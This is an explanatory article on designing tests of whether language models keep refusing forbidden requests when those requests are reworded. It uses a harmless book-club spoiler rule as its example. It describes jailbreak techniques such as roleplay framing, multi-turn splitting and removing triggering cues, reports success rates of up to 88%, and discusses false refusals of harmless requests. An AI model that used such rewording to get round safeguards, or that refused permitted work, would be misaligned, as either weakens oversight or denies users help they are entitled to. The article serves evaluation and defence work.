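# Testing whether language models still refuse a harmful request when it is reworded

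## What a refusal is and what a rephrasing test asks

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject, including some that their developers don't want them to help with. A refusal is a response in which the model itself declines to give what the user asked for. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and many add separate programs to block what the training misses. A rephrasing test measures how much these safeguards depend on wording. The tester sends a direct request, which plainly states what the user wants without hiding the purpose, and reworded requests, which ask for the same thing in other words or in another setting. The tester then counts how often the system answers each.

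The examples here use a harmless request in place of a harmful one. In them, a publisher runs an assistant for book clubs whose one rule is never to reveal how a novel ends. A reader types "Tell me how the novel ends", and the assistant replies that it can't give the ending away. Several quite different mechanisms could have produced that reply.

### How a chatbot comes to decline

The simplest refusal training uses example requests paired with the desired replies. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that can call outside tools, used 80 harmful requests and 80 harmless ones. The harmful requests share eight short refusals in rotation, so each refusal appears ten times, and the harmless requests have ordinary answers. Training runs through the set three times, and each pass makes the paired replies more probable. For the book-club assistant, the publisher would collect 80 requests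 for an ending, pair each with a polite "no", and add 80 questions about characters or publication dates with normal answers.

Nothing in such a set marks which feature of a request calls for the refusal. It might be the meaning, or the word "ends" if most of the 80 requests happen to contain it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, report that stock refusal sentences push models towards superficial cues like this and so cause false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. A book-club assistant with that flaw might decline to say when the club's meeting ends. The training method also matters, because Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that it changes how a model computes a refusal internally.

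Commercial training is more elaborate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage version. In the first stage, a model receives a request together with the written policy for that subject, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so that it learns to reason from the policy without being given the text. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring program grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

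Under the older scheme, the scoring program rewarded the model for correctly choosing whether to comply or refuse, given the intent the request implied. The newer scheme, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead. It gives each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. If the publisher adopted this scheme, a reply that disclosed the ending would get a reward of zero however helpful it was, and a bare "no" would get a small one. A reply that discussed the novel's themes without revealing the last chapter could get a large one. Refusal then becomes a matter of degree, so a tester who only searches replies for "I'm sorry" will miscount refusals.

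A safety filter is a program separate from the model, often a smaller model (a guard model), that checks the request or the answer and can block it. In the book club, an input filter would check the reader's message before it reached the assistant. A filter on the answer would check the assistant's draft, and could catch a revealed ending even when the request had looked innocent. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several filters at once, each checking for one kind of violation. When a filter flags a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Filters can also be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning can flip a guard model's verdict.

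Two Anthropic products show the difference between a model and the filters around it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable, which anyone can use, has safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos, which is offered to vetted users, relaxes some of those safeguards. If Fable consistently blocks a request that Mythos answers, the difference comes from the safeguards around the model. Anthropic accepts that Fable's filters also block some harmless work.

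Companies can also act against a user's account. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. The same words can therefore get different replies for different people, and a tester whose earlier messages raised concern may no longer be testing the product that everyone else uses. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) encountered denials, removed information and suspended accounts when they tested four chatbots in spring 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November.

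The reader in the book club sees only that no ending was given, but a tester has to know which layers of protection were switched on. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the developer system that other companies' software connects to, and the consumer product with its full set of protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attacks on the model without its production safeguards and states that the results measure only one layer.

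### Four ways to change a request

Synonym substitution replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure, as in "Tell me how the book concludes." A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence, as in "What happens to everybody in the last chapter?" Neither version adds a reason for the assistant to answer beyond those in the direct request.

Roleplay framing puts the request inside a scene. For example, the reader asks the assistant to play the novelist reminiscing with an old friend about writing the final pages. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) notes that developers have programmed systems to stop one well-known roleplay attack, but that roleplay can still succeed, particularly when combined with other techniques.

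A reader can also spread the request over several turns of conversation. They ask who the main characters are, then what each of them wants, then what the situation is just before the last chapter, and finally what changes. Only the last message asks for the ending, and even that one looks mild if a filter checks it alone. GAO describes attackers who use "small, seemingly benign steps" and so avoid the direct request that would set off a safeguard.

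Roleplay and long conversations change more than the wording. They also add context, which can properly affect whether an answer is acceptable. If the publisher meant the rule to protect people who are still reading, a member who has finished the novel can fairly expect an answer about its last scene, but not if the rule is absolute. The tester needs to settle which rule applies before calling any answer a failure.

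### Why a reworded request might get an answer

All four changes test whether the safeguard responds to what the user asks for or to how the user words it. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. They wrote two versions of a technical question that asked for exactly the same information. o3 answered in full when the question used dry engineering language and gave no purpose, but refused when the wording was slightly more open about the aim. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first version as a technical calculation and identified the second as disallowed. Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to training that centres on the intent a prompt implies.

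That is one pair of prompts with one printed reply to each, and at least three explanations could produce such a pair:

- **Non-recognition.** The system did not register the reworded request as a request for the forbidden thing.
- **Accepted context.** The system registered what the user wanted, but treated the new setting as making it acceptable.
- **Chance.** A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so identical requests can draw different replies. The direct request would sometimes have got an answer as well.

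They predict different results, at least in their pure forms.

| Explanation | Direct request, sent many times | Reworded request, sent many times | Model's separate rating of the reworded request | New words kept, new setting removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recognition | Almost always a refusal | Often an answer | Low harm | Still often an answer |
| Accepted context | Almost always a refusal | Often an answer | High harm | A refusal again |
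| Chance | Now and then an answer | An answer about as often | Same as for the direct request | No change in the rate |

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a way to get the separate rating. A model predicts whether it will refuse a request, states its confidence, and rates the request's harm from 1 to 5. It then receives the same request in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the rating, and its reply is sorted into one of four grades from full refusal to full compliance. The 300 requests cover ten sensitive topics and range from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each has two paraphrases, which makes 900 items per model. The study was designed to test whether models can predict their refusals, but a tester can also use the data to compare what a model rates as harmful with what it answers.

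A low rating is fairly good evidence of non-recognition, since the model missed the harm even when asked about it directly. A high rating is weaker evidence of accepted context, because the question itself draws attention to harm that the model may have overlooked in ordinary conversation.

Chance is easy to underestimate. Suppose the book-club assistant gives the ending away in 5% of attempts, whatever the wording. A tester sends the direct request once and most likely sees a refusal. The tester then sends twenty reworded versions, once each. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets the ending is

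1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64.

In nearly two out of three such tests, the tester would find a rewording that seemed to work, even though wording had no effect. In general, if *p* is the one-try rate (success counted on a single attempt), the best-of-K rate (success counted if any of K attempts succeeds) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra apply the same logic from the defender's side. The attacker is allowed *n* attacks, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. To rule out chance, the tester has to give the direct request as many attempts as its rewordings get.

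The explanations can also be true at the same time. For example, an input filter may fail to detect that the novelist scene is a request for an ending, while the model behind it detects this and complies anyway.

### The same question before chatbots

Before chatbots were trained to refuse requests, researchers were already testing whether rewording a text changed a program's verdict on it. They tested text classifiers, programs that assign a text to one of a few categories, such as positive or negative film reviews. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built TextFooler, a program that replaces words with others of similar meaning until the classifier changes its verdict. They counted an altered text as a valid test case if the classifier's verdict on it differed from its verdict on the original and the similarity score between the two texts reached a set minimum. They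 also wanted human readers to give both texts the same label and find the altered one natural.

BERT, then a new and powerful language model, classified 86.0% of short film reviews correctly before the substitutions and 11.5% after them, with about one word in six changed. On longer reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with only 6.1% of words changed. Human judges checked a sample of the altered sentences, and Jin and colleagues concluded that the substitutions had preserved the meaning.

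Others examined the substitutions more closely and disagreed that they preserve meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate individual word swaps from four attack methods, and estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks changed the meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 swaps made by another method, PWWS, and found that only 20.2% used a synonym in the right sense. Most of the rest used a synonym for a different sense of the word. For example, a thesaurus lists both "commend" and "urge" under "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it".

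Chiang and Lee's standard is strict, because a word can fit a sentence without being listed as a synonym in their reference database. Even so, the two critiques together remove much of the early evidence, because a classifier isn't wrong to change its verdict when the meaning changes. Tests of chatbots can make the same mistake. If a test rewords "Tell me how the novel ends" as "Tell me how novels end", a model that refuses the first can answer the second without failing, because the second is a different request.

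The same question is harder to answer for refusal-trained models. A classifier returns a label from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot writes free text that a human or automated judge has to assess. The chatbot's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, and it can act out scenes and hold long conversations, which the film-review classifiers could not do.

### Who runs these tests, and why

Developers run these tests before release to find out, in Anthropic's words, "whether training holds up under pressure". Anthropic's safety evaluations cover clear violations, ambiguous contexts and long conversations, and the findings can lead to changes before launch. For example, when Anthropic found that a tool for operating computers could help people generate spam, it first built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

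Developers also use the tests to compare one model with the next. On OpenAI's set of disguised requests for cyberattack help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI explains that the fixed prompts in Astra's system card came from programs instructed to defeat past models, so those models should be expected to score low. To check whether Astra had learned more than its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that had supplied no training data.

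Outside testers are independent, and some get access that ordinary users lack. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails, and that Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its filters. Testing a version without guardrails shows whether the model could have produced the harmful answer at all.

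Legislators and regulators want evidence about the products people use. Steel and colleagues, at McGill University, timed their audit to Canada's Bill C-34 of June 2026, which would place safety duties on consumer chatbots. They ran 420 multi-turn attacks on four companies' products, and 145 of them (35%) produced the harmful content in full. The rate ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive. They argue for regulation on the grounds that a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers, while one that refuses too little faces no comparable pressure. They therefore measured only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

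## Choosing requests and checking that the rewording asks the same thing

Before running a rephrasing test, the tester has to check that each direct request is harmful, because answering a harmless one breaks no rule. The tester then has to check that each reworded request still asks for the same thing as the original. Rewording can change the meaning, as many of the early word-swap attacks on classifiers did.

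### Requests that really break the rule

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare methods of attack. There are ten requests for each of 16 categories of violation, which Chu and colleagues took from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. When each request was sent once, unchanged, before any attack was tried, the attack success rate already ranged from 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) to 52% (Vicuna 7B). In some categories, including adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

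Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that the policies, on any reasonable reading, allow a model to answer, so answering them does not show that a model is unsafe. One of the adult-content requests asks for tips on using dating apps, and another asks how adult websites charge their subscribers.

They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their study. It forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. A common fault was asking whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. In the book club example, the equivalent is "Can you explain how novels end?", which an assistant can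 answer with "Yes, which novel?" without revealing an ending. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 3, whose sample answers they published, refused the one request that was a clear violation.

The item-by-item audit covers only ten of the 160 requests. It shows that the set has a serious fault, but not how much of the 31% to 52% comes from harmless requests and how much from unsafe models or mistaken grading.

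Harmless requests distort a rephrasing test in a predictable direction. Suppose a share *h* of the requests is harmless, the model answers all of those, and the tester counts every such answer as a failure. If the true success rate on the remaining requests is *a*, the measured rate is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*.

Suppose 48 of 160 book-club requests (30%) ask for things the assistant may freely discuss, and the tester counts its answers to all of them as disclosures. On the other 112, the assistant gives the ending away for 2% of direct requests and 40% of reworded ones. The tester will then measure 31.4% for direct requests and 58% for reworded ones. Rewording made a disclosure twenty times as likely, but the measured rate less than doubles. The measured rate for direct requests also makes the assistant look far worse than it is.

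A test has what social scientists call content validity if its items represent what the test is supposed to measure. To check this, the tester can write two notes beside each request, one quoting the rule and one stating what an answer would have to contain to break it. For "Tell me how the novel ends", the second note might read "any event from the last chapter". If the tester can't write the second note, they should drop the request.

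How people select requests also affects how clearly the answers can be graded. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had 13 openly available models answer five published request sets, then graded the answers with each set's scoring method in turn. The share of HarmEval answers counted as unsafe had a standard deviation of 0.197 across scoring methods, compared with 0.107 for StrongREJECT and 0.108 for JailbreakBench. HarmEval's makers had kept requests that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic, but toxic wording doesn't determine what an unsafe answer would contain. The makers of StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench had looked for specific requests that a model could fully satisfy in a written answer.

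Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether different sets of requests ranked the models in the same order of safety on the same subject. For fraud they mostly did, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation was only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. They treat this analysis as exploratory because they matched subjects by label, and a label such as "privacy" can cover different things in different sets. Still, a tester who finds that one model is safer than another on privacy should repeat the test with a second set before trusting the result.

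Comparing subjects within one set is also risky, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests. Those on one subject might be easier than those on another, which Chouldechova and colleagues compare to setting a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. A higher success rate on adult content wouldn't show that the model's safeguards are weaker there.

### Near-copies and triggering cues

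AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets, has a different problem. Its requests are openly harmful, but many of them are almost the same request. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured this with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

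cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which reaches 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction.

Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, over 45% are near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% are almost exact copies at 0.99. When Golchin and Wetter lowered the threshold to 0.85, only about 11% of the requests still counted as unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, another popular set, has far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, with 16% at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size.

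Duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter grouped AdvBench requests with a similarity above 0.9 and kept one from each group, which left 207 of the 520. If a model answers half the requests, the standard error of that rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is 2.2 percentage points for 520 independent requests and 3.5 points for 207. Duplicates also give some kinds of request more weight. If 60 of 100 book-club requests ask who the murderer is, an assistant that always withholds the murderer's identity will score at least 60%, even if it reveals other plot details, such as who gets married.

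A tester should still check the threshold by reading a sample of the groups before deleting anything, because two requests that differ by one word can be for different things. Requests in these sets also often start with the same words, which Golchin and Wetter note can raise all the similarity scores. They chose an embedding model meant to reduce this effect.

The repetition comes partly from what Golchin and Wetter call triggering cues, which are words or phrases that sound negative and may cause a refusal whatever the request is. Some cues, such as "steal", sound bad in almost any context, while others, such as "without getting caught", are made of ordinary words that sound bad only in combination. Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and triggering cues were prominent in all three lists.

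Suppose every request in the book-club set contains the word "spoil". An assistant that refuses whenever it reads "spoil" will get a perfect score, but it will reveal the murderer to anyone who asks without using that word. The set can't be used to distinguish this assistant from one that understands the rule.

Golchin and Wetter also argue that the sets are unrealistic, since even unskilled wrongdoers rarely describe their plans so openly. That is plausible, but they counted phrases in the test sets without comparing them with a sample of real attackers' messages. Open wording is also useful in a control condition, because the direct request is supposed to make its purpose plain. A tester can keep the plain requests as the control, remove the near-copies and vary the vocabulary. A low attack success rate on such requests alone does not prove that a model is safe.

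### What has to stay the same

A reworded request is equivalent to the direct one if it seeks the same information at the same level of detail, and a full answer would be equally useful for the forbidden end. The vocabulary, word order, politeness and language can all change, as can whether the request is phrased as a question or a command.

Suppose that the novel is a murder mystery, and that the direct request is "Tell me who the last chapter reveals as the murderer."

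| Version | Information sought | Specificity | Use to someone who wants the ending | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which character turns out to have done it?" | The murderer's identity | One character | The same | True rewording |
| "Does the detective solve the case?" | One fact about the ending | Yes or no | Slight | Vaguer |
| "How do crime writers usually hide the murderer?" | A writing technique | General | None | A different request |

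Testers are most likely to accept the vaguer version by mistake, because it concerns the same novel and chapter, and a "yes" does break the publisher's rule a little. But if the assistant refuses to name the murderer and then says that the detective succeeds, it may be responding to the smaller disclosure, so the tester can't attribute the change to wording. Testers can also make the opposite error and accept a version that is too specific. If a version asks for the murderer, the motive and the decisive clue, a full answer reveals more than the original request asked for.

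Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how refusals change as requests move further from their source. They took harmful requests from a training set and had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless remainder at three distances. Level 1 keeps every person, thing and action and changes only the words. Level 2 may drop one person, thing or action, and level 3 may drop any number of them. For example, one remainder asks how to open an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The level 2 version omits "legally", and the level 3 version asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

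They gave these requests to small models they had trained to refuse the harmful originals. The table shows the results for two training methods, each with one fifth of the weight on refusing harmful requests and the rest on answering harmless ones. Prefilled training is a variant in which each refusal in the training data follows a few words of apparent agreement.

| Version of the harmless request | Refused after ordinary refusal training | Refused after prefilled refusal training |
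|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| Level 1, words changed | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2, may drop one element | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Level 3, may drop any elements | 45.4% | 31.7% |

Dropping content greatly affected how often the models refused, while changing only the words made almost no difference. All of these requests were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. Xue and colleagues conclude that training had tied refusal to harmless features of the harmful examples, such as the events they mention. A harmful request that loses details when it is reworded may therefore get past a refusal because it no longer resembles the training examples, regardless of how the model judges its intent. The models were small, the harmful requests came from a single training set, and refusals were counted by looking for stock phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact percentages won't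 carry over to a commercial chatbot. The three levels are still a useful template, because a tester who prepares each request at all three can see whether success rises when the words change or only when content is lost.

#### Does the purpose have to stay visible?

Rewording a request often hides the purpose that the direct version shows. Whether the two versions are still equivalent depends on the rule being tested. The publisher's rule protects the murderer's name, so it applies equally whether the reader wants to ruin a friend's evening or settle a bet. Other rules depend on what the user intends to do, so a version that hides the purpose may not be equivalent under them.

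Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built a request set around this second kind of rule, which depends on intent. Each of its 115 groups contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Only the apparent purpose changes, while the subject, kind of help, level of detail and complexity stay the same. They argue that a good model should help fully with the harmless version and hold back details in the other two. On that view, deleting a malicious purpose changes which case the request belongs to, so a fuller answer may be correct. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 answered a technical question once the wording gave no purpose. That looks like a failure under a rule about information but is debatable under a rule about intent.

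Uppaal and colleagues also tested each ambiguous request in five wordings. Averaged over 20 models, 53% of these groups of five got only safe answers, 21% only unsafe ones, and 25% a mixture. The mixed groups suggest that wording matters near the boundary, but chance can also produce them. If a model gave an unsafe answer 6% of the time whatever the wording, about 27% of its groups would be mixed (1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27). The 25% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of wording than as an estimate of it.

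### Checking a pair

Testers have three main ways to check that a reworded request asks the same thing as the original: measuring embedding similarity, having a language model compare the two requests, and asking human raters.

Embedding similarity is the easiest check to run. It is good at finding near-copies and can catch gross errors, but because it measures overall resemblance, it can't establish whether two requests ask for the same thing. "Who does the last chapter reveal as the murderer?" shares most of its words with "Who does the first chapter introduce as the detective?", which any reader may ask. It shares hardly any with "Which character turns out to have done it?", which is a true rewording. A strict threshold may well accept the first pair and reject the second. Jin and colleagues set a minimum similarity score, but Hauser and colleagues later found changes of meaning that it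 hadn't prevented.

A language model can check the rewording against written criteria. *DARWIN* (2026), which describes a system that develops attacks and defences together, gives GPT-4o the original and disguised requests and asks whether they have the same objective. The model must compare the action requested, the intended outcome and any essential targets or constraints, and a shared topic isn't enough. The disguised request can use new wording, another language or a fictional frame, but it can't ask for prevention or general discussion in place of the harmful help. If the match is partial or ambiguous, the objective counts as not preserved. These criteria would correctly reject "Does the detective solve the case?"

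This strictness means the tester will lose some valid pairs, probably the heavily disguised ones in particular. Showing the model both requests is also risky, because the original can suggest a meaning that nobody would find in the disguised version alone. *DARWIN* instructs the model not to fill in missing intent from the original. A stronger precaution is to show the model only the reworded request, have it write one sentence describing what the user wants, and then compare that sentence with the direct request.

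Another model-based check uses entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. *D-Judge* (2026) keeps an original text and its rewording only if each entails the other. Its texts are chatbot answers, but a tester can adapt the check to requests by turning each one into a statement about what a full answer would tell the reader. For example, "The reader learns who the murderer is" would, in most mysteries, entail "The reader learns whether the case is solved", but the second doesn't entail the first. The check therefore catches the vaguer rewording, which a similarity score might miss.

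A tester can also work backwards from the answer. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), a model reads an answer and reconstructs the request it would satisfy. If the reconstruction asks for the same information as the original request, the answer probably fulfilled it. The method was designed for grading answers, but it also exposes rewordings that ask for something different. If the assistant fully answers "How do crime writers usually hide the murderer?", a reader couldn't tell from the answer that the original question asked who the murderer is in this novel. A refusal can repeat the request ("I can't tell you who the murderer is"), so a reconstruction can match even though the assistant disclosed nothing.

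Human raters remain the standard for checking the other methods, provided that they rate blind, which means they see the two requests in random order and don't learn which is the original, which model received them or what it replied. A rater who has read a shocking answer is likely to decide that the request asked for it. A good question for the raters is "Would a complete answer to A give a person everything they wanted from B?", followed by the same question with A and B swapped. The tester should include some pairs that are known to differ, to see whether the raters notice, and should report how often the raters agree with each other. For technical subjects, the raters need to know the field, because a layperson can't tell which missing detail makes an answer useless.

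Uppaal and colleagues combined several of these checks. One model wrote the requests, and a model from another company checked them and sent back versions whose purpose was too obvious or too faint. Four people then judged that the three versions in each group shared a topic in 100% of cases and that the ambiguous version was properly ambiguous in 97.8%. However, the 25% figure depends on rewordings of the ambiguous request, which the published human ratings don't cover. The first model wrote these rewordings under an instruction to preserve the meaning. A tester who borrows a request set should check whether anyone reviewed the paraphrases as well as the original requests.

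For a test with hundreds of pairs, a sensible approach is to use embeddings to remove near-copies, a model to reject doubtful pairs, and people to rate a random sample of the rest. If the raters reject 10% of the sample, the tester can estimate that about 10% of the pairs still in the test are bad.

### A rise from 4% to 88%

Golchin and Wetter ran the best-known comparison based on triggering cues. They had a model rewrite each request to remove the cues, and they report that the rewrites kept the malicious intent and all relevant details. They then sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Grok 4.

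| Request set | Requests used | Direct request, mean success | First rewording, mean success | Lowest and highest model on the first rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 79.71% to 95.65% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 70.50% to 89.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 73.96% to 96.53% |

The rewriting method was developed on AdvBench and HarmBench, but the result on StrongREJECT shows that its effect isn't limited to those two sets. The researchers removed 25 requests from StrongREJECT that also appear in AdvBench, and they tested Claude Sonnet 4 on it in place of Sonnet 3.7, which was no longer in service. The figures in the table don't depend on repeated attempts, which the study reports separately. The rise is too large and too consistent across models to be chance.

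Golchin and Wetter conclude that cues largely drive the models' refusals, and that the sets therefore overstate how safe the models are. The first conclusion doesn't follow, because the cues aren't the only difference between the two versions. The rewriting also changed the setting, moving requests out of the real world. A book-club version of the experiment shows what the comparison is missing.

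| | Plain question | Scene with a novelist |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | "Spoil it for me: who is the murderer?" | The novelist's friend says "Spoil it for me: who is the murderer?" |
| **Cue absent** | "Who is the murderer?" | The novelist's friend says "Who is the murderer?" |

The study compared the top left cell with the bottom right. If the assistant refuses the first and answers the second, the word "spoil" may have caused the refusal, the scene may have caused the answer, or both may have been needed. Testing the two empty cells would distinguish these explanations. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes the kind of baseline needed for the bottom left cell. It changes how a request sounds, keeps the length within a factor of two of the original, and adds no roleplay, fiction, persuasion or claim of authority.

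Part of the rise could also come from the requests being unfamiliar, rather than from any particular word. Xue and colleagues found that their models refused harmless requests less often the further those requests were from the training examples.

#### Did the rewordings ask for the same thing?

The published examples give some reason to doubt that the rewordings ask the same thing as the originals. Labelbox's *The AI safety illusion*, a company presentation of the study, uses the replacement of "manipulate" with "impact" as an example of removing a cue. To manipulate someone is to influence them unfairly, and "impact" leaves out the unfairness. The rest of the sentence might restore it, but the swap alone doesn't preserve the meaning. Several of the paper's sample rewordings are also far longer than their originals and ask for details the originals left open. At least one adds a protective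 purpose, so it could well fail the criteria in *DARWIN*.

Golchin and Wetter report no separate check of the pairs and relied on the grading to catch bad ones. The judge rated each answer against a short description of the original harmful aim, so an answer to a rewording that had lost that aim should have been rated safer. This is a reasonable safeguard, similar to working backwards from the answer. But GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewordings and judged the answers. If it mistakenly treats two requests as equivalent when writing, it may make the same mistake when grading.

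The two arms also had different grading instructions. For a direct request, the judge rated the answer's safety on a five-point scale. For a reworded request, the judge used the same scale but also saw the original aim and had to consider whether any detail, even an abstract or fictional one, could do harm if someone adapted it. That makes an "unsafe" rating easier to reach. A second rating, for practicality, was supposed to counter this by excluding answers with no real-world use, but it excluded hardly any. On AdvBench, the judge rated 88.16% of the answers unsafe and 87.54% both unsafe and practical. The lowest passing grade for practicality covers ideas that are "not immediately operational" and need noticeable reworking, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that usefulness stay fixed.

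This difference probably matters little for the direct requests, because a plain refusal is safe under either set of instructions, but it could matter a good deal for the reworded ones. The study lacks a simple control, which would be to send the models innocent requests with the same kind of fictional setting and grade the answers with the same instructions. If the judge rated 30% of those answers unsafe, the 88% would be weaker evidence that the models gave harmful answers to the reworded requests.

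An appendix compares the judge with three human experts, who rated 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge matched their majority verdict on safety in 90% of cases (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and on practicality in 94% (89% to 98%). Pairs of experts agreed less often, in 82% of cases on safety and 77.33% on practicality. Golchin and Wetter take this to show that the judge is reliable.

The comparison favors the judge, because a majority verdict varies less than one person's. With three raters and two possible verdicts, either all three agree or they split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If *u* is the share of unanimous answers, pairwise agreement is *u* + (1 − *u*)/3. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives *u* = 0.73, so the experts disagreed on the safety of 27 answers out of 100. The same calculation gives 34 for practicality. An average expert matched the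 majority on safety in 0.73 + 0.27 × 2/3 = 91% of cases, about the same as the judge's 90%, though the majority included the expert's own vote. According to the appendix, most of the answers also received the same verdict, and if 88% of a sample is unsafe, a judge that labels every answer "unsafe" will be right 88% of the time.

More importantly, the experts rated the answers. They didn't judge whether the reworded request asked for the same thing as the direct one, so the 90% and 94% figures don't show whether the two requests were equivalent.

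#### How much of the result survives

Bad pairs alone are unlikely to explain away the rise. Suppose that a share *q* of the AdvBench rewordings asked for something else, and that every one of them wrongly counted as a success. The success rate on the valid rewordings would then be

(0.8754 − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If half the rewordings were invalid, the rate would still be 75%. About 87% of them would have to be invalid to bring it down to the 3.86% for direct requests. This calculation assumes that the judge graded the valid pairs correctly, so it doesn't account for a judge that too often labels fiction as harmful. But the combined error from invalid rewordings and misgrading would have to be very large to remove the effect.

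Another reason to want a replication is that Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to benefit from a finding that the standard public sets are inadequate. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and the paper includes its prompts and settings, so others can rerun the experiment with a different judge and fill in the missing cells.

The comparison is good evidence that a low success rate on AdvBench-style requests is a poor guide to how these ten models handle the same subjects in another form, but weak evidence that the negative words caused the difference. The models are older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable systems, so the percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for current products.

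## Comparing the direct request with the reworded one

Suppose the tester has a valid pair of requests. The direct one is "Tell me who the last chapter reveals as the murderer", and the reworded one is "Which character turns out to have done it?" If the assistant answers the reworded request with the murderer's name, it has broken the publisher's rule, but the tester can't yet tell whether the rewording made a difference. The assistant might name the murderer however anyone asks, or it might have done so this time by chance.

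The direct request is the baseline. If the assistant almost always refuses it but often answers the reworded version, the rewording made the difference. One refusal isn't enough to show that the assistant almost always refuses the direct request, but many published comparisons treat it as enough.

### Four groups of requests

The full design has four arms, which are groups of trials that differ only in the request. Two arms contain forbidden requests, and two contain harmless requests of similar length and vocabulary.

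| Arm | Book-club example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, direct | "Tell me who the last chapter reveals as the murderer." | The assistant gives this answer in any wording |
| Forbidden, reworded | "Which character turns out to have done it?" | The safeguard works equally well in other words |
| Harmless, direct | "Tell me who the first chapter introduces as the detective." | The assistant refuses every question about the plot |
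| Harmless, reworded | "Which character turns up to investigate?" | The new wording changes replies or grades whatever the request is |

Testers often leave out the harmless arms, which makes an assistant that refuses everything look perfectly safe. They can also use the harmless reworded arm to check the grading, a check that Golchin and Wetter's comparison lacked. If the judge marks many replies about the detective as disclosures, it is reacting to the new wording.

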